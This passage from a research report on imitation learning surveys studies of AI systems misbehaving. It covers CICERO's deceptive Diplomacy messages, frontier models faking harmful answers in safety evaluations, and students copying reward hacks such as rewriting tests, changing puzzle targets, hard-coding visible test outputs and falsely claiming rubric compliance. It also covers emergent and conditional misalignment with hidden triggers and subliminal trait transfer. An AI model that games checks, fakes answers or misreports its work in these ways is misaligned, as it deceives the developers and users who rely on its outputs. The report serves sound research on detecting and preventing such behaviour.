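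The model with a cap of 1500 did not outplay its demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, whereas a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated one in this way. Moves became less varied as the cap rose, which fits their explanation, but three caps are too few to establish it. They also stress that the method removes errors and gives no evidence that an imitator can find ideas beyond a human expert's reach. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) likewise states that errors must be uncorrelated to be removed, and adds that an imitator can gain by combining specialists who mostly stay within their own subjects.

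### Random errors and consistent ones

Majority voting happens when the model picks an answer, but Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, asked whether training itself favours the truth. He trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

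The usual measure is pair accuracy, the percentage of problems on which the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one particular wrong solution. Krestnikov showed that this can be misleading. Suppose a problem has ten possible random errors. A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its data gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each error 5%, so its pair accuracy is 100% even though it doesn't favour the truth. He therefore also calculated the correct solution's share of the combined probability of the correct solution and every error his generator could produce. A model that merely reproduces frequencies scores 50% on this measure, however many errors are possible.

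| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: pair accuracy | Random errors: correct share | One false rule: correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 19% | 47% |
| 12 million | 84% | 32% | 48% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44% | 48% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59% | 49% |

The last column includes only problems whose right and wrong solutions are equally long, because shorter text tends to get a higher probability. Every model appears to favour the truth over random errors on pair accuracy, but only the largest does on the share, by nine points. Small models put some of their probability on text that never occurred in training, so their low shares don't mean they favour errors. In a related test, a model with 3.5 million parameters gave the correct solution a share of only 64%, even though its data contained no false rule.

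None of these models favoured the truth over a consistent false rule. Models of up to about 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast, with a correct share of around 55% against random errors and 50% against a single false rule. Models did favour the truth over one other false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this.

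An earlier version of his paper claimed that the more complicated a false system is, the more strongly models filter it out. He withdrew the claim after checking it with the new measure. Going from one false rule to two had raised pair accuracy from 47% to 79%, but the correct share stayed at 48%.

Pair accuracy has some use, since a developer who picks the most likely answer benefits as long as the errors stay scattered. When the largest of the four models solved new problems this way, it got 53% right after training on random errors and 36% after training on a false rule. These are tiny models trained on artificial maths, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones. Still, his results give designers no reason to expect that training will filter out a misconception that the demonstrators share.

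### Shortcuts that nobody checked

People tend to take the same shortcuts because they find the same steps tedious. Shortcuts can also be easier to predict than careful work, which makes an imitator more likely to repeat them.

Suppose technicians record the pressure in a tank every morning. On 60% of days they read the gauge, and on the other 40% they copy the previous day's figure. The imitator is given the log but not the gauge reading, and a true reading is equally likely to be any of 20 values. The best possible imitator gives yesterday's figure a probability of 0.4 + 0.6/20 = 0.43 and each of the other 19 values 0.03. If it samples from these probabilities, it repeats yesterday's figure 43% of the time and otherwise makes one up. If the temperature is lowered to zero, so that it always picks the most likely figure, it repeats yesterday's figure every day, even though the technicians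 copied it on only 40% of days.

If the imitator has the gauge reading as input, it gives the true reading a probability of at least 60%, and having it output the most likely figure removes the shortcut. This method fails if the technicians copy on more than half the days. Testing on held-out logs would not reveal the problem, as with the doctors' missing charts.

### Deception in CICERO and in chat models

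Text written by people contains many lies, and some of it shows how to lie well. The best-known test case is CICERO, which Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Players don't have to keep their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022) describes how Meta trained CICERO's language model on about 40,000 online games containing almost 13 million messages between human players. Over 40 games in an online league, CICERO scored more than double the human average.

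A separate planning program chose CICERO's moves and predicted the other players'. To keep the messages honest, the researchers made the language model write messages that fitted CICERO's planned moves for that turn. Filters then discarded messages that were nonsensical or would hurt CICERO's position, such as one warning a player of a coming attack.

In *AI deception* (2024), Park, Goldstein and colleagues looked at records of CICERO's games and found clear cases of deceptive play. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea, promised England its support there, and then told Germany that England believed it. In another game, CICERO went offline for about ten minutes and later said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

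The girlfriend story gained CICERO nothing, so it probably came directly from imitating how people chat. The broken promises probably came from the planner, which could revise its moves as negotiations went on and gave no weight to keeping promises. A message could therefore match CICERO's plan when sent and be false by the time it moved. The planner was also responsible for withholding news of an attack, because the filter used the planner's estimates. In the North Sea case, the language model had learned reassuring phrases from people, and the planner supplied a reason to use them. The two sources overlap somewhat, since the planner was also penalized for straying too far from how humans would play. We can't tell from the game records alone how much each part contributed.

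CICERO imitated people who lied, but it did not become an expert at lying. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran two dozen games between CICERO and people, and concluded that it won through strategy and struggled to deceive and persuade.

More recent evidence from chat models also suggests that human text is not the whole explanation. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) tested more than 80 models with harmful requests. Instead of refusing, many gave fake answers that only appeared to help. Models of similar ability, even within one family, differed widely, whereas one might expect models with similar pretraining to behave alike if dishonesty came mainly from pretraining on human text. The study attributes the faking more to post-training choices than to reasoning ability. Across 41 models, the correlation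 between faking and capability was weak (0.21) and could easily be due to chance.

The study did not vary the human text, so it cannot show that it is harmless. Models may learn how to deceive from people, and later training may determine when they do it. Post-training often includes supervised fine-tuning, so the choice of demonstrations may also affect when models deceive.

### Vetting the demonstrations

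Most remedies fit a formula from Sagheb and Losey, in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*. In the notation used earlier, the imitator minimises

$$-\sum_{(x,a)} \; \sum_{a' \in C(x,a)} R(x,a')\,\log \pi(a' \mid x).$$

C(x, a) is the set of actions the person might have meant to take when they took action a in situation x. R gives each of those actions a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it deserves copying. Ordinary behaviour cloning puts only the recorded action in C and sets every R to 1. To do better, designers need a basis for choosing R or C that the recordings do not provide.

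The simplest option is to select good demonstrators. Chess has ratings based on who wins, but many jobs have no comparable measure. If the car dealer picks the staff with the best sales, it may well pick David. Sales are a proxy reward, so selecting on them brings back the risk of specification gaming that imitation was supposed to avoid. A narrow group of similar experts can also share the same errors, which then no longer cancel out.

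Filtering sets R to 0 for bad demonstrations and 1 for the rest. Chen and colleagues suggested removing buggy code from the training data, or labelling all the code by quality and asking the model for the high-quality kind. They noted that most people find it very hard to write bug-free code, so developers might have to find it with formal analysis or other measures of quality. (Automatic tests can also pass work that merely games them.)

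Human reviewers also miss some lies, and they tend to miss the skilful ones. Suppose 100 demonstrations contain lies, 80 of them clumsy and 20 skilful, and reviewers catch 90% of the clumsy lies and 10% of the skilful ones. Of the 26 lies that remain, 18 are skilful. The imitator trains on far fewer lies, but the skilful share has risen from 20% to 69%.

Weighting allows values of R between 0 and 1. In some methods, experts grade a sample of the demonstrations. Others compute the weights from the demonstrations alone, on the assumption that common or consistent behaviour is correct. One method that Sagheb and Losey describe sets R to the probability the previous version of the imitator gave the action. This works well when the most common action is right, but it makes a shared mistake more likely. If 60% of people share a misconception, perfect training with these weights raises the imitator's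 probability of repeating it to 69% after one round and 77% after two.

Sagheb and Losey's own method, Counter-BC, tries to infer what the person meant to do. C contains every action within a distance Δ of the recorded one, and R is the imitator's current probability for each action, rescaled to add up to one within C. The imitator can therefore learn an action near the recorded one that the person never took. Because neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, it usually learns a simpler, more consistent pattern. If someone's joystick movements wobble around a straight path, Counter-BC can learn the straight path.

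One method for learning from imperfect demonstrations was tested on demonstrations from 20 people, existing recordings and simulated demonstrators. It improved average performance over ordinary behaviour cloning by 10% to 39% on three simulated tasks, and by far more on a car-racing game. When controlling a real robot arm in air hockey, it hit the puck more often than ordinary cloning and two other methods for imperfect demonstrations.

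Counter-BC needs no labels, but it assumes that people's errors are small and that they are all trying to do the same thing. The designer also has to choose Δ. If Δ is zero, the method is ordinary cloning. If Δ is large enough to include every possible action, any policy that confidently picks a single action in each situation gets a perfect score, whatever the person did. The method can also lose legitimate differences between people. If some drive round an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the robot will probably learn only one route.

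It might correct a slip like Ben's if his error were a small movement of a joystick. It would not help with David, who lied on purpose, because even a perfect account of his intentions would reproduce the lie.

Imitation learning therefore needs some outside source of truth. Li and colleagues trained models on prompts with false rules but used textbook answers as the targets, which raised accuracy by 9.2% on average over the base models. The training was still imitation, with the same kind of loss as before, but the targets came from people who already knew which rules were false. If a textbook is wrong, the model will learn its error in the same way.

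Where no textbook exists, someone can redo part of the work. The dealer could pick past chats at random and have a mechanic test the brakes on the cars involved before anyone drives them. If 5% of the chats contain a false claim about the brakes, checking 60 at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one. If only 1% do, the same chance requires 299 checks. A mechanic can show that a claim was false, but to tell whether Ben, Carla or David made it, the dealer would also need to know whether anyone had tested the brakes and what the gauge had shown.

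## Reward hacks and hidden traits copied from AI-written demonstrations

Many of the demonstrations that language models now learn from come from other language models. A developer gives a strong model (the teacher) thousands of tasks, runs an automatic test on each response, and fine-tunes a smaller model (the student) on the responses that pass. The test is a proxy reward, and the teacher may have passed it without doing the task, so the test may not be the outside source of truth that the used-car dealer lacked.

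This filter removes failed attempts but keeps every reward hack, because a hack passes the test by definition. Hacks therefore become a larger share of what remains. Suppose a teacher tries 1,000 hard problems, solves 100, cheats on 20 and fails the other 880. Hacks make up 2% of its attempts but 17% of the demonstrations left after filtering (20 of 120).

### A puzzle with an editable test

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which hacks can be counted exactly. It uses the Countdown puzzle, where a player combines a set of numbers to reach a target, using each number once. For the numbers 6, 10, 83 and 96 and the target 57, one solution is 83 − 96/6 − 10.

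The model receives two short Python files. One lists the numbers and the target, with a blank for the solution, and the other tests the solution. The model must return both files, so it can change the test as well as fill in the blank. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 if the solution is correct for the original numbers and target, which a simple program can verify. A hack is a response with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. A model can hack by rewriting the test to approve everything, or by changing the target to a number it can reach.

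Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 responses from o4-mini, telling it in the prompt that only a passing test would earn a reward. They did not ask it to cheat, but it occasionally did when it could not find a solution. As is common practice, they kept every response that passed the test. Of the 15,599 that remained, about 1.2% (roughly 187) were hacks.

They fine-tuned several small models on this set and then trained them with reinforcement learning. The reward was the proxy plus a basic reward for correct formatting. They used the true reward only for measurement. The table shows the share of hacks after training. The number before "B" in a model's name is its approximate size in billions of parameters.

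| Model | Reinforcement learning alone | Fine-tuning on the filtered responses, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | did not learn to hack | over 96% |
| Qwen3-8B | did not learn to hack | over 96% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | did not learn to hack | under 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | did not learn to hack | under 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | did not learn to hack | near zero |

Of the eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. One, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ended up hacking about 60% of the time. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that Llama-3.1-8B may have resisted because of differences in its earlier training, but they did not test this.

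Right after fine-tuning, every model in the table had a hacking rate close to zero, so a developer who tested at that stage would have found almost nothing wrong. Later, as hacking became dominant in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, these two models solved fewer puzzles honestly.

Fine-tuning changes a model in many ways, so the table alone does not prove that the 187 hacks were responsible. Khalifa and colleagues found stronger evidence by removing every hack from Qwen2.5-7B's fine-tuning data and repeating the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the model's true reward rose to about 0.78, higher than with any other remedy they tried.

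### How a few hacks can take over

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that turns up in the model's own attempts. Each update in these experiments used 256 attempts, eight at each of 32 problems. If a student hacks at the same 1.2% rate as its demonstrations, about three of those attempts will be hacks, and each will earn full marks on a problem where honest attempts may fail. A student that hacks once in a million attempts will probably not produce any hacks in 600 updates.

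The demonstrations did harm because later training amplified the hacking that the student had copied from them. A student that only copied its demonstrator accurately would have hacked 1.2% of the time, which is perhaps tolerable.

To test whether the proportion of hacks matters, the researchers made fine-tuning sets of 2,000 examples containing 5%, 10% or 20% hacks. After reinforcement learning, Llama-3.2-3B hacked about 80% of the time in all three cases, though it reached that rate more slowly with 5%. With 5% hacks, Qwen2.5-3B hacked about 19% of the time and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B about 40%. With 10% or 20%, both reached roughly 45% to 52%.

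The results for Llama-3.2-3B suggest that the proportion of hacks in the training data matters more than their number. The model hacked less than 20% of the time after seeing about 187 hacks among 15,599 examples, but about 80% of the time after seeing 100 among 2,000. Souly and colleagues (2025) reported that a fixed number of poisoned examples can be enough regardless of dataset size. Khalifa and colleagues think their much smaller models need a higher concentration.

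Fine-tuning may also teach a student how to cheat. When Qwen2.5-7B hacked after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, it almost always rewrote the test, which is also how o4-mini tended to cheat. When Qwen2.5-3B hacked after reinforcement learning alone, it always changed the target. Either the different training or the different models might explain this. Khalifa and colleagues print an attempt by each model at the puzzle with the target of 57, which has a solution. The larger model wrote that an exhaustive search had found no solution and made the test accept any answer. The smaller one changed the target to 175, which it could reach with 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

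Reward hacking also spread to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, Khalifa and colleagues showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. They used another model, GPT-5-nano, to identify hacks among the solutions that passed the visible tests, and its labels agreed moderately to substantially with human labels. The hacking rate rose from 3% in the original Qwen2.5-7B to 38% after both stages of training. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after fine-tuning but rose to 17% after reinforcement learning. On harder problems from LeetCode, the final rates were 10% to 14%.

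When asked for a function that sums squares, Qwen3-8B wrote one that returned 6 for the list 1, 2, 3 and 14 for the list 1, 4, 9, as the visible tests required, and 0 for anything else. The o4-mini demonstrations were all Countdown puzzles, so none contained this hack. The students seem to have learned something more general about passing tests.

All of these models are small, and each hack took a single response in a setting where the model could edit its own test. Larger systems working over many steps could behave differently. Khalifa and colleagues note that researchers have documented the same kind of test tampering in the systems AI companies use for training.

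### When a model does the grading

A short program can check a Countdown solution, but developers often want to train models on open-ended work such as health advice or scientific explanations. They may write a rubric for each question and have a language model judge which criteria a response meets. The score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of the desirable criteria.

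*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to prepare a student for reinforcement learning on such scores. In supervised fine-tuning, the student trained on responses from a teacher that could see the rubric. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote the responses and the teacher, again with the rubric, guided each token. Both students then trained on scores from the same judge, Qwen3-32B.

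On a set of science questions, the fine-tuned student increasingly wrote that its answers were correct, complete, or met the rubric. When asked for a derivation in statistical physics, it wrote that its answer included the derivation and was at least 7,000 words long, and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks for these claims. The other student wrote out formulas and scored 0.648.

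After 600 updates, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the responses from the fine-tuned student and 1.7% from the distilled one. A phrase search can flag legitimate sentences, so Wang and colleagues had the judge grade the flagged responses again, with instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. The fine-tuned student's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the distilled student's fell from 0.894 to 0.889.

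The original scores had also stopped being useful for training. On 41.2% of the questions, all eight of the fine-tuned student's attempts received full marks, so the rubric score did not distinguish real answers from empty ones.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned student learned these claims from its teacher. They had told the teacher to maximise the rubric score without mentioning the rubric, and its responses may have included claims about their own quality alongside real answers. Reinforcement learning could then have reinforced the claims because the judge rewarded them. But Wang and colleagues did not remove the claims and repeat the training, as Khalifa and colleagues did with their hacks, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

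In a second run, the teacher was not told to maximise its score, but the student learned a different trick, which was to outline answers without giving them. When asked why solid-state drives do not need defragmenting, it wrote an instruction to "provide a quantitative example" and received 30 points out of 30. Regrading lowered that student's average score from 0.677 to 0.362. Rewording the teacher's instructions is therefore not enough to prevent hacking.

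The distilled students were still ahead, but by much less, in the main comparison on held-out science questions, which used a different judge that also ignored empty claims. The smaller fine-tuned student scored 0.682 and its distilled counterpart 0.735, while the larger fine-tuned student scored 0.815 and its counterpart 0.829. The results therefore don't show that fine-tuning always ruins what follows.

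### Narrow training with wide effects

A student can also pick up bad behaviour that appears nowhere in its demonstrations. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. When people asked the resulting model about subjects other than code, it sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

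Betley and colleagues also trained two kinds of control model. One learned from secure code written for the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure code, but in its training data users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned in the tests, so insecure code alone did not seem to cause the problem. The researchers proposed that the misalignment depends on whether the assistant's behaviour suggests bad intentions.

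Reward hacks can have a similar effect. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models on hand-picked examples of gaming harmless tasks, and the models also became misaligned more broadly. Hacks made up most of the training data, compared with about 1% in Countdown-Code.

Researchers can investigate how training on code can affect a model's answers about other subjects by comparing the gradients of training examples. An example's gradient is the direction in which training on it pushes the model's parameters. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples matched those of harmful answers on other subjects. The link was strong in a fine-tuned Mistral model, where a randomly chosen insecure example was a closer match than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time, but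 weak in a Qwen model, where the figure was 60.4% (chance would give 50%).

### When ordinary tests look clean

Real training sets usually contain far more good examples than bad ones. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that the good examples can hide misalignment instead of preventing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions.

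The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, as in a coding task. When 20% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o now gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%. The content of the answers was unrelated to code.

The trigger can be a subject as well as a format. In another experiment, 20% of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

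Dubiński and colleagues think that a model can fit bad examples either by behaving worse in general or by behaving worse only when the prompt resembles those examples. Mixing in good data makes the general change a poor fit, because the model would then predict the good examples badly. The conditional change fits both kinds of data. It results naturally from imitation, which trains the model to match the demonstrator in each situation separately.

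Training on good examples afterwards worked better, though not perfectly. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers on the ordinary test, but 0.41% of its answers under the coding prompt were still misaligned, about ten times the ordinary rate. That is far below the rates in the mixing experiments, and whether it matters depends on how many people use the model and what it can do.

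Some evidence from a more realistic setting supports this. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, gave safety training to models that had learned to reward hack. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the training removed misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests where the model carried out tasks as an agent.

### Telling the model that hacking is allowed

The control with a legitimate purpose suggests a remedy, known as inoculation prompting. Developers can state the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt, or say that it is acceptable, and then leave that statement out when people use the model. The instruction can then account for the bad examples, so training pushes the student less towards adopting the behaviour as a general habit.

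In reinforcement learning on Countdown-Code, Khalifa and colleagues added a sentence telling the model that it could override the test, and it did so nearly every time. When they removed the sentence afterwards, the hacking almost stopped. But the model's true reward fell early in training and only partly recovered, because it got little practice at solving the puzzles while it was cheating. Removing the hacks from the demonstrations before fine-tuning worked better.

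In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether inoculation stops reward hacking from leading to other misbehaviour. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that training rewarded gaming the tests. Without inoculation, models that learned to hack became more misaligned on three other evaluations, including one where an AI trading assistant could frame a human colleague for breaking the law. With inoculation, the prompt told the model that reward hacking was "considered aligned behavior in this case." These models also hacked, but they behaved about as well on the other evaluations as models that had never learned to hack.

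MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in their reinforcement learning experiments, and that Anthropic had started using it to train Claude. However, Jose and Stastny cite a replication in which Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

Moving the explanation from the prompt into training documents can also fail to prevent misalignment. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a way to help developers find and fix weaknesses. Afterwards, the model described reward hacking favourably and defended that view when challenged. But once it had learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents.

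Inoculation can leave triggers behind even when it is done in the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." When tested without that instruction, the model behaved well on ordinary questions. But harmless instructions, such as one to be a "maximally truth-seeking AI", brought the misalignment back. The same instructions did not cause misalignment in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

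Another test used data that can teach a model to answer as Hitler when a prompt contains a particular formatting instruction. Without inoculation, models gave his name as their own 31% of the time when given that instruction. Training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten models. When the researchers restored that prompt after training, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Telling the models never to adopt an unexpected character could also trigger the Hitler persona. A different inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers, so developers cannot assume that success with one wording will carry over to another.

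These leftover effects were smaller when the model had written its own training answers and when the data included the teacher's reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for wrong answers. After training, that prompt led to misaligned answers on other subjects 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself and 21.6% if Qwen3-32B had written them. In a similar experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 6.3% of the time after training on answers alone and 3.1% when the data included the reasoning behind them.

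### Traits in data that looks harmless

A careful reader could spot a rewritten test, a security hole or a poisonous recipe, but Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student model can acquire a trait from data that contains no visible sign of it. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on those numbers also came to prefer owls. They called this subliminal learning and found that it occurred mainly when teacher and student started from the same base model.

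Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation based on activations, the internal numbers that a network computes while processing text. They ran a model on the same prompts x with an instruction to love a certain animal and with a neutral instruction, then averaged the difference in its activations h:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{trait instruction}, x) - h(\text{neutral instruction}, x)\big].$$

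The result is a steering vector, a direction that changes the model's behaviour when added to its activations. The researchers also measured how fine-tuning had changed the student's activations under the neutral instruction. The change pointed in much the same direction as the teacher's vector.

To test whether the vector carries the trait, they added the vector to a model that had no instruction about animals. A student picked up the preference from numbers that model wrote. When they kept the instruction but removed the vector, the student picked up almost nothing. In a student that had already acquired the trait, undoing the change along its own vector removed more than half of the effect. The vector therefore explains most but not all of what they saw.

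Adding a vector for loving cats makes a model mention cats more often and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A filter can remove every mention of cats and still leave the pattern in the numbers. A student trained on those numbers learns to predict the pattern by shifting its activations along the same vector, which also changes what it says about cats. In a different model, the corresponding vector may affect numbers in another way. When Blank and colleagues added a vector from the OLMo model to OLMo, the model became worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with the same trait. A student from another model family is therefore unlikely to learn the trait from those numbers.

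The explanation also helps predict which traits students will acquire. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for 16 animals in a Qwen model. For four of the animals, adding the vector did not change the model's stated preference, and students did not acquire those preferences either.

Subliminal learning seems to depend on how the student is trained. In these experiments, it occurred when the researchers trained a small set of added parameters, but not when they updated the whole network. It also occurred only with an optimiser that scales each parameter's updates separately, although another group reports producing it with a simpler one. These conditions are common in practice, but not all fine-tuning meets them.

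Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, used training data more typical of ordinary distillation than number sequences are. Teacher models with a favourite animal wrote out their reasoning on school maths problems, and the researchers discarded wrong answers and any text that mentioned the animal. Across five models, fine-tuning on the rest raised the average probability that a student would name the animal by 3.3 percentage points. Most of that came from Gemma-3-4B, where the increase was 13.3 points, compared with about one point or less in each of the other four.

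In this experiment, every remaining demonstration had passed a test for the right answer and a search for the trait, so checking each example does not always stop a trait from passing on. The result does not show that a dangerous goal would pass on as easily, because the trait was a harmless preference for an animal and the effect was small in most of the models.

### Checking AI-written demonstrations

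Developers should first grade the demonstrations with something other than the test that selected them. For Countdown, they can check each solution against the original numbers and target. For open-ended answers, a judge can quote the required content from the answer, and a program can confirm that the quotation is real. An independent check may take a lot of resources, but developers only need to run it once on a fixed set of demonstrations, whereas a better reward has to work on every attempt during reinforcement learning. If checking the true answer is impractical, they can at least compare the files before and after each attempt. This would catch every hack in Countdown-Code, because each one changes something the model didn't need to change.

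Developers should next count the hacks. If the hacks are as rare as o4-mini's, this requires a random sample of a few hundred demonstrations, as with the car dealer's chats. It makes sense to check difficult tasks most closely, because o4-mini cheated when it could not find a solution. Developers should remove the hacks they find and measure the true reward again during reinforcement learning, because the near-zero hacking rates after fine-tuning were misleading.

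The student also needs testing with prompts that resemble its training data. If the data includes code, some questions about health or ethics should use a coding template. The developer can design these prompts more easily than an outside evaluator, because it can look up which formats and subjects the demonstrations contain. Detecting effects as rare as the 0.41% above takes an even larger sample.

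Finally, developers can use a teacher with a different base model. This removes the main condition for subliminal learning, but students can still learn hacks that are visible in the text. The students in Countdown-Code came from different model families than o4-mini, and several still learned to cheat from it. Changing the teacher can also leave more triggers behind, since Dubiński and colleagues found fewer when GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers. Developers who have to keep the same teacher can penalise early drift from the original model. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that this reduced the average increase in their maths experiment from 3.3 points to 0.9, with almost the same gain in maths accuracy. Rewording the prompts was less reliable.

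## How small errors grow over a long run

Suppose a team has vetted its demonstrations and trained an imitator that picks the demonstrator's action 99.9% of the time on held-out recordings. That figure measures accuracy only on single steps in situations the demonstrator reached. Over a rollout of hundreds or thousands of steps, the imitator's performance depends largely on what happens after its first mistake.

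### When one slip ruins the rest of the run

Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived the classic bound, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a short version of the reasoning. It assumes that the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation and that each correct step earns one point. The error rate e is the chance that the imitator picks a different action from the demonstrator in a situation from the demonstrator's own runs.

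Until its first slip, the imitator has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in familiar situations and e still applies. For the first slip to come at step t, the imitator must get t − 1 steps right and the next one wrong, which has probability e(1 − e)^(t−1). After that, the test figure says nothing about how it will behave. The bound assumes the worst, that the imitator never recovers and loses all H − t + 1 remaining points. Its expected loss is then

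$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} e(1-e)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \;\le\; e\sum_{t=1}^{H}(H-t+1) \;=\; \frac{eH(H+1)}{2} \;\approx\; \frac{eH^2}{2}.$$

The inequality holds because (1 − e)^(t−1) is at most one. The H² appears because a longer run gives the imitator more chances to make an error and leaves more remaining steps for each error to affect. The table shows the result for e = 0.001.

| Steps in the run (H) | Chance of no slip | Expected steps lost with no recovery | The bound eH²/2 | Expected steps lost if each slip costs one step |
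|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 4.9 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 368 | 500 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 9,001 | 50,000 | 10 |

At 1,000 steps, an imitator with the same 99.9% accuracy could lose anywhere from one step to more than a third of the run. A developer can't determine the loss from the accuracy figure alone, because it doesn't measure recovery. At 10,000 steps, the bound is larger than the run and therefore useless, although an imitator that never recovers would still lose 90% of the run.

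The calculation also assumes that slips are equally likely at every step. Suppose an imitator always gets the first step of a 1,000-step run wrong but would get every later step right in the situations the demonstrator encounters. Its average error rate is still 0.001, but it loses the whole run. When e is only an average, the safe bound is therefore eH² (or H, if that is smaller), twice the figure above. Developers should check where the errors fall as well as how many there are.

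Ross and Bagnell also constructed a three-state example in which a policy with error rate e loses an amount proportional to eH². But Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning copies the demonstrator perfectly in that example after a single recording. The example shows how much damage an error rate of e can do, but not whether cloning would ever produce a policy that bad.

They then proved that quadratic growth can be unavoidable. When the learner stores a separate choice for every situation at every step, any method has some task on which its expected loss is at least proportional to |S|H²/N, where |S| is the number of possible situations, H is the number of steps in a run, and N is the number of recorded runs. The loss comes from situations that no recording contains, where the learner knows neither what the demonstrator would do nor where its own actions would lead. Letting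 the learner consult the demonstrator during its runs does not improve this worst case. Knowing exactly how the environment responds to each action does help. For that case, they designed a method whose loss grows as H^1.5 when the demonstrator is deterministic.

### When longer runs need no extra recordings

Foster and colleagues showed that a practical version of behaviour cloning often has a much better guarantee. Let R be the largest total reward available in a run, n the number of recorded runs and |Π| the number of policies the system can represent. The older analysis bounds the loss by a multiple of RH log|Π|/n. Under the conditions below, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new bound is

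$$\text{loss} \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The bound on the imitator's loss has no separate factor of H, the number of steps in a run. If each step is worth up to one point, R equals H and the bound grows in proportion to the length of the run. If designers normalise the total so that a perfect run is worth one point however long it takes, the bound doesn't depend on length. For example, with a million possible policies and 10,000 recordings, the imitator loses at most 1.5% of the available reward with 99% probability, whether a run has 50 steps or 50,000.

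The improvement comes from checking whether a whole run matches instead of counting errors at each step. If the demonstrator and the imitator start from the same state, face the same random outcomes and never disagree, they earn the same reward. The expected loss is therefore at most R times the chance that they disagree at least once. This chance is the same whichever of them is in control, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement, so it can be estimated from the demonstrator's runs without any penalty for distribution shift. Cloning with the log loss used throughout this report keeps the chance low because the log-probabilities of the actions add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence.

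An imitator that slips once in 1,000 steps still has a 63% chance of slipping in a 1,000-step run, and the result doesn't change that. The classic bound assumes a fixed error rate, whereas Foster and colleagues assume a fixed number of recordings and show that the error rate then falls as runs get longer. If the chance of any slip in a run stays at 1%, the imitator slips about once in 10,000 steps when runs have 100 steps, and once in 100,000 when they have 1,000. This is plausible because longer recordings contain more examples, but only if examples from one part of a run help with the others.

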